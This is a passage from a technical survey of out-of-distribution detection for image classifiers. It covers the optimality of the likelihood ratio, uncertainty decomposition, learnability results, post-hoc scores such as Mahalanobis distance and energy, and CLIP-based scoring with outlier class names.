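A detector flags the inputs in some region. Its false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that fall in the region, and its detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that do. Adding an input x to the region raises the false-alarm rate by p_id(x) and the detection rate by p_ood(x), so a detector with a limit on its false-alarm rate should flag the inputs with the highest ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x).

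The proof is short. Let L be the region where the ratio exceeds τ, and let R be any other region. The difference p_ood(x) − τ p_id(x) is positive everywhere in L and nowhere outside it, so its total over L is at least its total over R. Writing D for a region's detection rate and F for its false-alarm rate, this means

D(L) − D(R) ≥ τ (F(L) − F(R)).

If R raises no more false alarms than L, the right-hand side is at least zero, so R detects no more OOD inputs than L. This holds at every threshold, so no other score has a higher AUROC or a lower FPR@95. The share of OOD inputs in the stream affects only which threshold is best. For instance, if 1% of inputs are OOD, an input is more likely OOD than ID only when its ratio exceeds 99.

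Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that the ratio contains no labels, loss function or classifier. Two networks that learned from the same photographs therefore have the same ideal detector, even if one separates cats from dogs and the other separates indoor from outdoor scenes. Like a density score, the ratio can reject a cartoon dog that the classifier labels correctly. The ideal detector changes only if the task combines detection with classification, for example by penalising both missed OOD inputs and wrong labels.

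Someone with samples from both distributions can estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to tell them apart. Benchmark makers have both samples, but a developer usually has only the ID sample. This matters because a score that is optimal for one OOD distribution can fail on another. For example, Li and colleagues use two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with ID inputs centred on 0 and OOD inputs centred on 2. The ratio is then e^(2x−2), which rises with x, so x itself is an optimal score and has an AUROC of 0.92. If the OOD inputs are centred on −2 instead, the same score has an AUROC of 0.08. A cautious developer might use the distance from 0, which has an AUROC of 0.86 in both cases. But if the OOD inputs cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its AUROC drops to 0.06. Every detector built from ID data alone therefore relies on an assumption about p_ood,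 even if its designer didn't make one deliberately.

### Other tasks call for other scores

Researchers often judge an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by how well it detects OOD inputs. Paplhám and colleagues object that OOD detection is only one of several tasks such an estimate might serve, and that each task has its own optimal score.

Two of the tasks concern when to withhold a prediction. The goal of *selective prediction* is a low average loss on the inputs the system answers, so the best score is the model's expected loss at x, called the *risk*. The goal of the *regret task* is to avoid losses that a better model would not incur. The *regret* at x is the model's risk minus the risk of the best possible predictor, which uses the true label probabilities. The model's risk is therefore the sum of an aleatoric part, A, which is the best predictor's risk, and an epistemic part, E, which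 is the regret.

Suppose 90% of annotators would call a picture a cat, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. Under the logarithmic loss, the risk is 0.62 nats, of which 0.33 is aleatoric and 0.29 is regret. If the loss only counts wrong labels, the risk is 0.1 and the regret is zero, because the model picks the more likely class.

*Active learning* means choosing which inputs to label for the next round of training. If only one input can be labelled, the best choice is the one whose label would most reduce the retrained model's error over the whole test distribution. An input with a large regret may be a poor choice if it resembles almost no other inputs.

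| Task | Optimal score for an input x |
|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Risk at x, or A + E |
| Regret task | Regret at x, or E |
| OOD detection | p_ood(x)/p_id(x) |
| Active learning, one label | Expected fall in the retrained model's error over all test inputs |

Mutual information suits the regret task. For a Bayesian predictor under logarithmic loss, it equals the regret averaged over the posterior distribution of the parameters. It is also the best score for active learning when the goal is to learn as much as possible about the parameters. It does not account for where OOD inputs fall.

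Paplhám and colleagues compared the scores on a one-dimensional problem where everything is known. A model predicts a number y from a number x between 0.01 and 1. The true curve oscillates quickly at the left end, the noise is largest at the right end, and the training density drops to 2% of its normal level around x = 0.4. They fitted the model to 50 training points. Deployment inputs were distributed uniformly over the whole range, and the same uniform distribution served as p_ood. For each score, they then selected the 20% of inputs ranked highest.

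Selective prediction rejected the noisy right end, the regret task rejected places where the fitted curve was wrong, and OOD detection rejected places where training data was sparse. The inputs chosen by risk and by regret had an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.26, so about 41% of each set was shared. Risk overlapped with each of the other scores by at most 0.01, and no remaining pair exceeded 0.35. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 0.11, so the inputs rejected by OOD detection and selective prediction overlapped far less than expected by chance. The designers deliberately placed the noise, the oscillation and the gap in different regions, so the example proves that the optimal scores can diverge, but they may diverge less on real data. When the same researchers ranked fourteen methods on real images, the best method again depended on the task.

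Their main theorem covers systems that have to limit both risk and regret while answering as many inputs as possible. Every optimal rule answers when

(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ,

for some λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ the rule is ordinary selective prediction, and at λ = 1 it depends on regret alone. The epistemic part never has the smaller weight because it counts against both limits, whereas the aleatoric part counts only against the limit on risk.

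A blurred cat might have A = 0.5 and E = 0, and a cartoon dog A = 0.05 and E = 0.35. At λ = ½ their scores are 0.25 and 0.20, so the system rejects the blurred cat first. Above λ = 0.56 it rejects the cartoon first. No value of λ produces the likelihood ratio. The theorem assumes the true values of A and E, which nobody has for an ordinary dataset with one label per image, so it describes an ideal detector but not how to build one.

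### What happens with unlimited ID data

Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that epistemic uncertainty does not measure whether an input is OOD. This challenges a common view, stated by Valdenegro-Toro, that OOD detection requires accurate epistemic uncertainty because OOD inputs should fall outside a model's knowledge. If a Bayesian classifier receives an unlimited number of ID examples, its distribution over parameters shrinks to a point and the plausible models all agree. Mutual information then falls to zero for every input, including OOD inputs such as airplanes, so it cannot distinguish them from ID inputs. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many examples the developer has collected.

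They illustrated this by training a linear layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of ResNet-18, a small image network trained on ImageNet-1k. They approximated the distribution over the layer's weights by a Gaussian (a *Laplace approximation*). As the training set grew, the Gaussian narrowed and performance worsened, approaching that of a layer with one fixed set of weights. However, they modelled uncertainty only in the last layer, and a method that also modelled uncertainty in the features might have behaved differently.

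The weakest step in the argument is the claim that all the parameters settle. In the model that Paplhám and colleagues used for their one-dimensional example, the remaining uncertainty about the weights has the covariance

Σ = (ΦᵀWΦ + 30 I)⁻¹,

where Φ holds the features of the training inputs, W is a diagonal matrix of inverse noise variances, I is the identity matrix and 30 is the strength of the prior. If a feature is zero on every training input, the data adds nothing to its entry in the matrix, and the variance of its weight stays at 1/30 however many examples arrive. An input that activates the feature remains uncertain forever.

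A pet classifier might have a feature that equals 1 when a photograph shows a wing and 0 otherwise. If no ID photograph shows a wing, the weight's variance never falls, so an airplane can still stand out. If one ID photograph in 10,000 shows a wing, such as a parrot's, the variance after n photographs is 1/(30 + n/10,000), assuming a noise variance of 1 and no overlap with other features. The variance takes 300,000 photographs to halve. After 3,000 photographs, it is only 1% below the variance for a feature that never occurs, which is consistent with Young's result for rare and new sources in small samples.

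The thought experiment therefore works for OOD inputs whose features also occur in the ID data, such as an airplane that the network represents much like a dog. It fails for inputs that depend on something the ID data never constrains. It also fails for the new scanner that might mirror its images, because images from the old scanner can't show whether it does. But these exceptions offer limited help to a detector. The remaining variance comes from the prior, which the developer chose, and a network trained on cats and dogs is unlikely to learn a wing feature. Pretraining on broader data could supply one, but features learned from ImageNet did not prevent the decline in Li and colleagues' demonstration, perhaps because few of them are exactly zero across thousands of pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks.

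Real training sets are finite, so epistemic uncertainty may still be a useful detector at ordinary sizes. But the argument shows that a more accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty is not necessarily a better detector.

### The ceiling on an ensemble's disagreement

Aldomà and colleagues derive their log M limit on an ensemble's disagreement from the way ensembles average predictions. Let p_m(y) be the probability that network m gives to label y, and let p̄(y) be the average over M networks. An average of M non-negative numbers is at most the largest of them and at least the largest divided by M:

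(1/M) max_m p_m(y) ≤ p̄(y) ≤ max_m p_m(y).

Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the labels, in proportion to p̄, gives

B ≤ H ≤ B + log M, where B = −E[log max_m p_m(y)].

H is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, and B is what the entropy would be if only the most confident network counted for each label. Averaging the networks' predictions can add at most log M to B. Mutual information is also at most log M, because it is the average of log(p_m(y)/p̄(y)) and no p_m(y) is more than M times p̄(y). For five networks the limit is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the ensemble reaches it only when no two networks give any probability to the same class.

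The number of classes also limits mutual information. An ensemble that classifies cats and dogs cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many networks it has. With ten classes the limit is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so adding networks beyond ten does not raise the maximum.

Aldomà and colleagues infer that different degrees of shift may produce similar scores once disagreement saturates. This matters for measuring how unusual an input is, but less for a yes-or-no flag, since a bounded score can still rank every OOD input above every ID one, as the likelihood ratio would if rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The more serious failure occurs when all the networks confidently choose the same wrong label, which leaves disagreement well below its maximum.

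Their illustration supports this reading. It uses the same five networks and the same mixture of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers (from SVHN) as their accuracy test. The entropy stayed within the bounds, as it must. House numbers became more common as entropy rose, but the high-entropy region also contained many CIFAR-10 images, so rejecting everything there would have caused many false alarms. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 images. It mostly rose and fell with aleatoric uncertainty. That pattern persisted when the researchers swapped up to half of the "cat" and "dog" training labels, which raised aleatoric uncertainty and left epistemic uncertainty roughly constant.

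The networks were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10 and were often unsure about ID images, so their uncertainty on ID and OOD images was likely to overlap. A more accurate ensemble might separate the two groups more clearly, so the experiment is better evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is.

### When ID data is enough

Each of these limits concerns a particular kind of score. A broader question in learning theory is whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the task learnable for a collection of ID and OOD pairs if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the number of ID examples grows. The same rate must hold for every pair in the collection. They also define learnability in terms of AUROC.

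Without restrictions on the pairs, OOD detection is not learnable under either definition, because ID and OOD inputs may overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detectors based on fully connected networks can learn the task only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each. That allows 256^3,072 possible images, and a guarantee that relies on this number being finite has little practical value. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

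Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition so that an algorithm may draw as many ID examples as it needs, with no limit fixed in advance. The task remains impossible if all we know is that ID and OOD inputs do not overlap. Suppose ID inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 except for a tiny gap, and all OOD inputs fall in the gap. The algorithm has to stop sampling eventually, and the gap may be too narrow for its sample to reveal. If it accepts the space between its examples, it may accept every OOD input, and if it rejects that space, it rejects nearly all ID inputs.

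They also show that if a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) across all such pairs. At α = 1%, this bound is 0.99%, while a detector that never flags anything has an error of 1%.

Stronger assumptions make the task learnable again:

| What the developer can assume | Learnable with no fixed sample size? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
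|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and an ID or OOD density with a known degree of smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

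If the gap between ID and OOD inputs is known, the algorithm accepts every input closer than that gap to a training example. The accepted region contains no OOD inputs and, with enough training examples, covers nearly all the ID data. A smooth density has a similar effect because it cannot jump from zero to a high value, so it puts little weight near the boundary. If the ID region is convex, the algorithm accepts the convex hull of the training examples. This fails if almost all ID inputs lie exactly on a circle, since the convex hull of finitely many points on a circle touches the circle only at those points. Requiring the ID inputs to have a density excludes such cases.

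These assumptions are hard to defend for raw images. The average of two pet photographs is a double exposure, not another pet photograph, so the ID region is not convex. Covering a region ten times as wide as the gap can take on the order of 10^d balls in d dimensions, which is infeasible for d = 3,072. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a gap is more plausible in the features of a suitably trained network. But the network may map an airplane to features among those of dogs, leaving no gap.

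Even a guarantee that holds limits only the average error, so a detector can still fail on rare inputs. Most developers would accept a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of ID inputs, but if one in ten thousand cat photographs shows a hairless cat, the detector could flag all of those and stay within that rate.

The impossibility results describe the worst case over a collection of distributions, and real photographs are not chosen to defeat a detector. Garov and Chaudhuri think existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties. The theorems here do not establish how far a real classifier's score falls short of the likelihood ratio, how often an ensemble's members agree on a wrong label, or how wide the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is in a given network's features. These quantities have to be measured using actual OOD data.

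## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

An experimenter who trains a classifier from scratch knows every image it learned from. If the training set contains only airplanes, cats and trucks, a photograph of a dog is OOD whether OOD is defined relative to the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or the declared classes. The experimenter can also retrain the network without one of the classes and see how a detector responds to images of that class.

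*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark that mistakenly included a class from the training data in its "OOD" set. Treating that class as familiar therefore counted as an error, and the AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC to 0.911.

### Four standard scores

Most of these experiments use *post-hoc* detectors, which compute an OOD score from an existing classifier. Their appeal, according to *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024), is that nobody has to retrain the classifier. Four scores appear throughout the literature:

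| Score | Formula | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − max_c p_c | Class probabilities |
| Energy | −ln Σ_c exp(z_c) | Logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_c (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c) | Features, class averages and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from φ to the k-th closest training image's features | Features of the training images |

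Here p_c is the probability of class c, z_c is its logit, φ is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and the matrix Σ describes how features vary within classes. In this form a high score suggests an OOD input.

MSP uses the highest *softmax* probability as its score and treats a high value as evidence that the input is ID. Softmax converts logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, so logits of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" give the same 95% dog probability as logits of 10 and 7. The energy score also depends on the overall size of the logits. The energies here are −4.05 and −10.05, so the energy score ranks the first image as more likely to be OOD. A simpler variant of the energy score uses only the largest logit.

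The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much they normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 within each class. An input 3 units from the average on the first feature alone scores (3/3)² = 1, while an input only 1 unit away on the second alone scores (1/0.5)² = 4. The method in effect models each class as a multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian), with the same shape for every class. Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about shape. Researchers usually scale the feature vectors to the same length before computing it.

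### What the features contain

Logits are computed from the features, so none of the four scores can detect a difference that is absent from the features. Li and colleagues estimated how much ID and OOD features differ by training an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns to separate them using examples of both. The oracle approximates the likelihood ratio in feature space. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), all trained on ImageNet-1k. The OOD sets were ImageNet-OOD, Textures (photographs of patterned surfaces) and iNaturalist (photographs of wild species). On the harder sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate ID from OOD features.

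Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses.

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, largely because it uses every direction in feature space when only a few distinguish a given set of OOD images. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the ViTs it closed nearly all of the reducible gap. But the directions chosen for one OOD set did not transfer to others. For the smaller ViT, the 32 directions selected with ImageNet-OOD improved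 detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse.

Some methods are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data. For instance, *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the distance between the input and a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, which reduces the influence of directions shared by every class. For the ViTs, it performed little or no better than the plain distance.

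Paplhám and colleagues found a similar gap in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Their near-OOD images showed the faces of drawings, dolls, statues and animals. A linear classifier on the network's features, trained with examples of both ID and near-OOD images, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98, while the fourteen uncertainty methods they tested reached only 0.48 to 0.68. Part of the 0.98 reflects where the images came from, because ordinary human faces from the same web collection as the dolls could also be separated from the ID photographs, with an AUROC of 0.94. Within that collection, the classifier still separated human faces from the others with an AUROC of 0.96.

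In other cases the features lack the relevant information. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. This task did not require learning features that separate cats from dogs, because the other two classes were vehicles. The features of dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

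### Confident answers to unfamiliar images

Scores based on logits miss OOD images that a classifier labels confidently. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The network labelled many of the dogs "truck". Its confidence on dogs had almost the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

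They then measured how often this happens with ImageNet-1k as the ID set, using fourteen networks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP missed 66.5% of OOD images on average across networks and test sets. The largest logit, the energy score and the entropy each missed over 60%. The average conceals large differences between test sets, as the miss rates for a ResNet-50 show:

| OOD set | MSP | Largest logit |
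|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 80% |
| iNaturalist | 70% | 70% |
| Textures | 66% | 54% |

All these rates are below the 95% expected from random guessing, so the scores do help detect novel images. But they fail much more often on some kinds of image than the averages suggest. On the "striped" class within Textures, every logit score did about as well as chance, because the networks were as confident about striped surfaces as about ID images.

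The opposite error, low confidence on an ID image, also limits these scores. It can occur when a photograph has several valid labels or when the classifier gets the image wrong. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* calls the difficulty of separating misclassified ID images from OOD images an overlooked limitation of existing detectors. Confusing the two is harmless in some applications, because the system should withhold both predictions, but it lowers performance on OOD benchmarks.

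### Hybrid scores, an extra class and outlier exposure

If features and logits fail on different images, combining them should help. Li and colleagues tested this by rescaling the Mahalanobis and MSP scores and adding them. The sum beat both individual scores for some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate published hybrid, was no more consistent. Neither method could help with the dogs that had the features of cats, because the logits depend on the same features.

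Another remedy is to add a "void" class trained on OOD examples. To see how well this generalises to other OOD inputs, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the void class, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The model detected that bottles and cans, which resemble cups, were OOD, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

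*Outlier exposure* keeps the original classes and trains the network to be undecided about OOD examples. The training loss is

L = ℓ(ID image, correct label) + α ℓ(OOD image, equal probability for every class),

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and α sets the weight of the second term. The idea resembles the flat target of a Prior Network. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with photographs of other objects as the OOD examples and α = 0.5. Detection improved on most test sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs.

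The method that produced this improvement also lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on images of the ten known classes that came from other collections or had artificial corruptions such as blur, snow and noise. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images apparently made it worse at recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. The loss may be larger or smaller in other settings, because the experiment used one small network, one source of OOD examples and one value of α. The result is still a good reason to measure accuracy under covariate shift before adopting the method.

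### Better scores from the same training data

Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained only on ID classes are unsuited to OOD detection and that this problem has no easy fix. Defenders of these methods have responded mostly by developing better detectors.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigates why the Mahalanobis distance detects OOD images well for some networks and badly for others that classify just as accurately. It tests the distance on NINCO, a collection of images that contain no object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the distance missed 31.3% of the NINCO images for one ViT and 58.2% for SwinV2-B, which is more accurate on ImageNet.

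Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian all have nearly the same length, close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the total variance and ‖μ‖ is the length of the class average. The good ViT roughly fitted this pattern, but SwinV2-B's feature lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. Images with long feature vectors received high OOD scores whether or not they were OOD, and OOD images with short vectors went undetected. Artificially lengthening the vectors of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. This also explains why the distance often misses a plain black image, whose weak activations produce a short vector.

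Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the distance. This requires no OOD data or retraining. It consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets. The best combination of network and score missed 18.4% of NINCO images. Some of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so it is less clear which images count as out-of-distribution here than in the experiment with dogs.

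Müller and Hein attribute the improvement to a better Gaussian fit, but a result from Li and colleagues complicates that explanation. They took the class Gaussians fitted to a ResNet-50's features and moved the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. With each step, the Gaussians described the ID features less well, but the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose. A better model of the ID data is therefore not always a better detector. Normalising may work mainly because it removes feature length, which was only weakly related to whether an image was OOD.

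Li and colleagues took their features from the end of the network, and earlier layers may preserve differences that later ones discard. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) adds information about how an image's representation changes from layer to layer to several existing scores. The comparison covers 152 pairings of network and test set in which detection was not already near its maximum:

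| Original score | Average fall in FPR@95, in points | Pairings improved, of 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 8.8 | 127 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 8.7 | 142 |
| Mahalanobis distance with normalised features | 4.3 | 131 |

The gains are moderate and not universal, but they suggest that an oracle limited to the final features misses information available elsewhere in the network.

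The logits may also contain information that the standard scores don't use. A photograph of a tiger should raise the logits of related classes such as "lion" and "leopard", while a striped fabric might raise only the logit for "tiger". *Mining the Shadows* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of this pattern and of why training that strengthens it can improve detection. The explanation assumes that an OOD image shares superficial features with one class but lacks the features that class shares with related classes. That seems reasonable for striped fabric but less so for a dog that a network classifies as a cat, since a dog has much in common with other animals. The pattern also requires many classes, because a network trained only on cars and trucks has no related classes to compare.

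Other researchers change how the classifier is trained. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) considers classifiers trained on a single narrow domain, which tend to learn few features beyond those that separate their classes. Its method uses a second network, the *teacher*, to guide training towards a wider range of features. On average over eight benchmarks, this improved detection of both images from other domains and new classes within the same domain. The paper calls the second task "largely unsolved". The Mahalanobis distance applied directly to the teacher's features had an FPR@95 of 1% on images from other domains, but 81% on new classes within the domain.

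These replies are largely compatible with the original criticism. The defenders show that average performance on particular test sets can improve a good deal without OOD data, which counts against the claim that no easy fix exists. The critics also claim that no score built from ID data alone suits every kind of OOD input. This follows from the likelihood ratio, regardless of how well the current best detector performs. The directions that helped on one test set and hurt on two others are an example.

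### Fourteen methods on several tasks

In theory, OOD detection, selective prediction, the regret task and active learning each have a different optimal score. Paplhám and colleagues tested whether the ranking of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty also changes from task to task in practice. They compared fourteen methods, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace approximations and networks that output Dirichlet distributions.

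The experiments measured regret on datasets in which several people had labelled every image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so if 45 out of 50 annotators chose "cat", the reference probability of "cat" is 0.9. The DCIC suite contains eight sets of specialised images, such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL contains faces with several guesses of each person's age.

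The table shows how similarly two tasks rank the methods. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means opposite ones.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret task, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret task and OOD detection | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.21 | 0.64 near, 0.47 far |
| Regret task and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
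| OOD detection and active learning | 0.34 near, 0.35 far | −0.21 | 0.21 near, 0.31 far |
| Regret task and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The first row is needed because random variation between training runs could also produce low correlations. The regret ranking is very stable on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL, so random variation does not explain the disagreement between tasks. The ranking is unstable on three of the DCIC datasets, which the medians exclude.

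Some methods ranked very differently across tasks. On CIFAR-10H, DDU, which fits a density to the features, ranked first of the fourteen methods at far-OOD detection and second at near-OOD detection, but thirteenth in active learning. SWAG, which samples network weights from a distribution fitted during training, ranked second on the regret task, but eleventh at near-OOD detection and twelfth at far-OOD detection. A developer who chose a method by its OOD-detection AUROC would have rejected SWAG, although it was one of the best at identifying avoidable errors.

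On some data, active learning did worse than random choice even with a perfect estimate of regret. When Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which DCIC images to label, accuracy was 0.2% to 4% lower at the median than with random choice. On the age data, the same strategy beat random choice by 3% to 8%.

Selective prediction is the exception to the disagreement, since it ranks the methods much as the regret task does. This agreement comes mainly from the data, because on most of these datasets the images with the highest total risk also have the highest regret, so one score can serve both tasks. On one set of tree images, total risk and regret diverged after training on the annotators' full range of answers, and the correlation between the two tasks' rankings fell to 0.25.

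The study used just one network architecture per dataset, and its fifty annotators can only estimate the true label probabilities. Measured regret also includes errors from an unsuitable model or imperfect training, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

### Whether estimates separate the two uncertainties

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty is useful as an OOD score only if it does more than track ambiguity. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on ImageNet-1k with twelve methods that produce a range of plausible predictions. They split each method's total entropy into expected entropy (the aleatoric part) and mutual information (the epistemic part). The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method and as high as 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. They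 concluded that the two estimates capture much the same thing.

Mucsányi and colleagues considered whether the data alone could explain the correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Ambiguous images are relatively scarce in ImageNet, so a network should have higher epistemic uncertainty about them, which makes some correlation unavoidable. Using disagreement between human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty, they estimated that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. They also found that the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network had a correlation of only 0.15.

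Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can also be strongly correlated, so a high correlation between their estimates may be accurate. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the networks' true regret was 0.87, because the networks made most of their avoidable errors on ambiguous images. The objection is strong for CIFAR-10, where 0.87 is close to the values that Mucsányi and colleagues considered a failure. It is weaker for the DCIC datasets, where the true correlation was at most 0.62 with networks trained on the annotators' full range of answers, and for ImageNet, where nobody in this exchange measured true regret. The figure of 0.45 is also inconclusive, because it relies on the networks' own estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

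Datasets where risk and regret clearly differ provide more direct evidence, because separate estimates should be most valuable there. On two such DCIC datasets, Paplhám and colleagues compared the best weighted sum of each method's two estimates with the method's best single estimate. At the median, the sum was only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off between risk and regret. So a high correlation does not prove failure, but current methods seem to separate the two uncertainties poorly even where the data would allow it.

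### From small classifiers to large pretrained models

The experiment with dogs demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. A network can ignore most of what is in a photograph when it has to separate only three classes, but not when it has to separate 1,000, including many breeds of dog. Pretraining a model to match images with text favors learning still more. The AUROC of 0.537 on dogs is therefore not an estimate of how a large pretrained model would perform on an unfamiliar animal.

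The choice of OOD set affects the results just as much. With the same score, the same ResNet-50 missed 80% of one set and 54% of another. An average over three sets would therefore change if the researchers replaced Textures with a collection as hard as ImageNet-OOD. DDU was the best method at far-OOD detection in the uncertainty benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues, but the worst in the ImageNet test by Mucsányi and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.675. That test's OOD inputs were artificially corrupted photographs of known classes, which are ID by the definition that Zhang and colleagues proposed. The Mahalanobis distance did best there, but the researchers had tuned it on the same level of corruption, and its advantage disappeared at the next level up.

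Methods can rank differently on the same task when the scale changes. Mucsányi and colleagues ran thirteen tasks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on nine of them the rankings for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less. They advise developers to test a method at the scale where they intend to use it. This is harder for a large pretrained model than for any classifier in these experiments, because the model's pretraining data is usually opaque.

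## Benchmark tests of large pretrained image models

A developer can build a detector from CLIP without further training. CLIP has an image network and a text network, both pretrained to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. To set up a classifier, the developer describes each known class in a short phrase such as "a photo of a cat". The text network turns each phrase into a vector, and the image network does the same for each incoming photograph. The classifier predicts the class whose phrase vector has the highest *cosine similarity* (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths) to the image vector.

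### Matching images to a list of names

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced the standard OOD score for this setting, *maximum concept matching* (MCM). If s₁ to s_K are an image's similarities to the K known classes, the simplest form of the score is

MCM = max_i exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

and a low value suggests an OOD image. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to MSP, with similarities in place of logits.

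The aim is to flag images that match none of the names, but MCM does this indirectly, because it depends only on the differences between an image's similarities to the names. Suppose a photograph of a tabby has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", while a photograph of an airplane has a similarity of 0.18 to "dog" and 0.08 to "cat". The airplane matches both names poorly, yet MCM is 0.525 for both photographs. The largest similarity, without the softmax, separates them (0.30 against 0.18).

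### Adding the names of likely outliers

Another way to catch the airplane is to put "airplane" on the list as a name that counts as OOD. The softmax then runs over the known classes and the outlier names together, and the score becomes

S = (largest probability of a known class) − β × (largest probability of an outlier name),

where β sets how much a match with an outlier name counts. Suppose the tabby has a similarity of 0.10 to "airplane" and the airplane photograph has one of 0.30. With β = 0.25, the tabby scores 0.292 and the airplane 0.237, so a threshold can now separate them.

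This method needs no OOD images, but somebody has to guess the names of possible OOD classes. EOE asks a language model for them. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text. For near OOD inputs, its method, MM-OOD, gives the model LLaVA the most typical photograph of each known class and asks it to name similar-looking things outside the list. This worked poorly for far OOD inputs, because LLaVA's suggestions stayed too close to the photographs. For those inputs, MM-OOD first groups the known classes into broad categories and asks for names unlike them. An image generator then draws one of the suggestions, and LLaVA receives the drawing before it proposes the final name. A developer therefore has to choose a procedure before knowing which kind of OOD input will arrive.

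The table gives averages for the far test. The known classes were types of bird, car, food or pet, and the OOD images showed wild species, textures and scenes. EOE and MM-OOD used twelve outlier names for every known class.

| Score | Source of outlier names | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 0.9864 | 5.84% |
| Largest similarity | None | 0.9954 | 1.59% |
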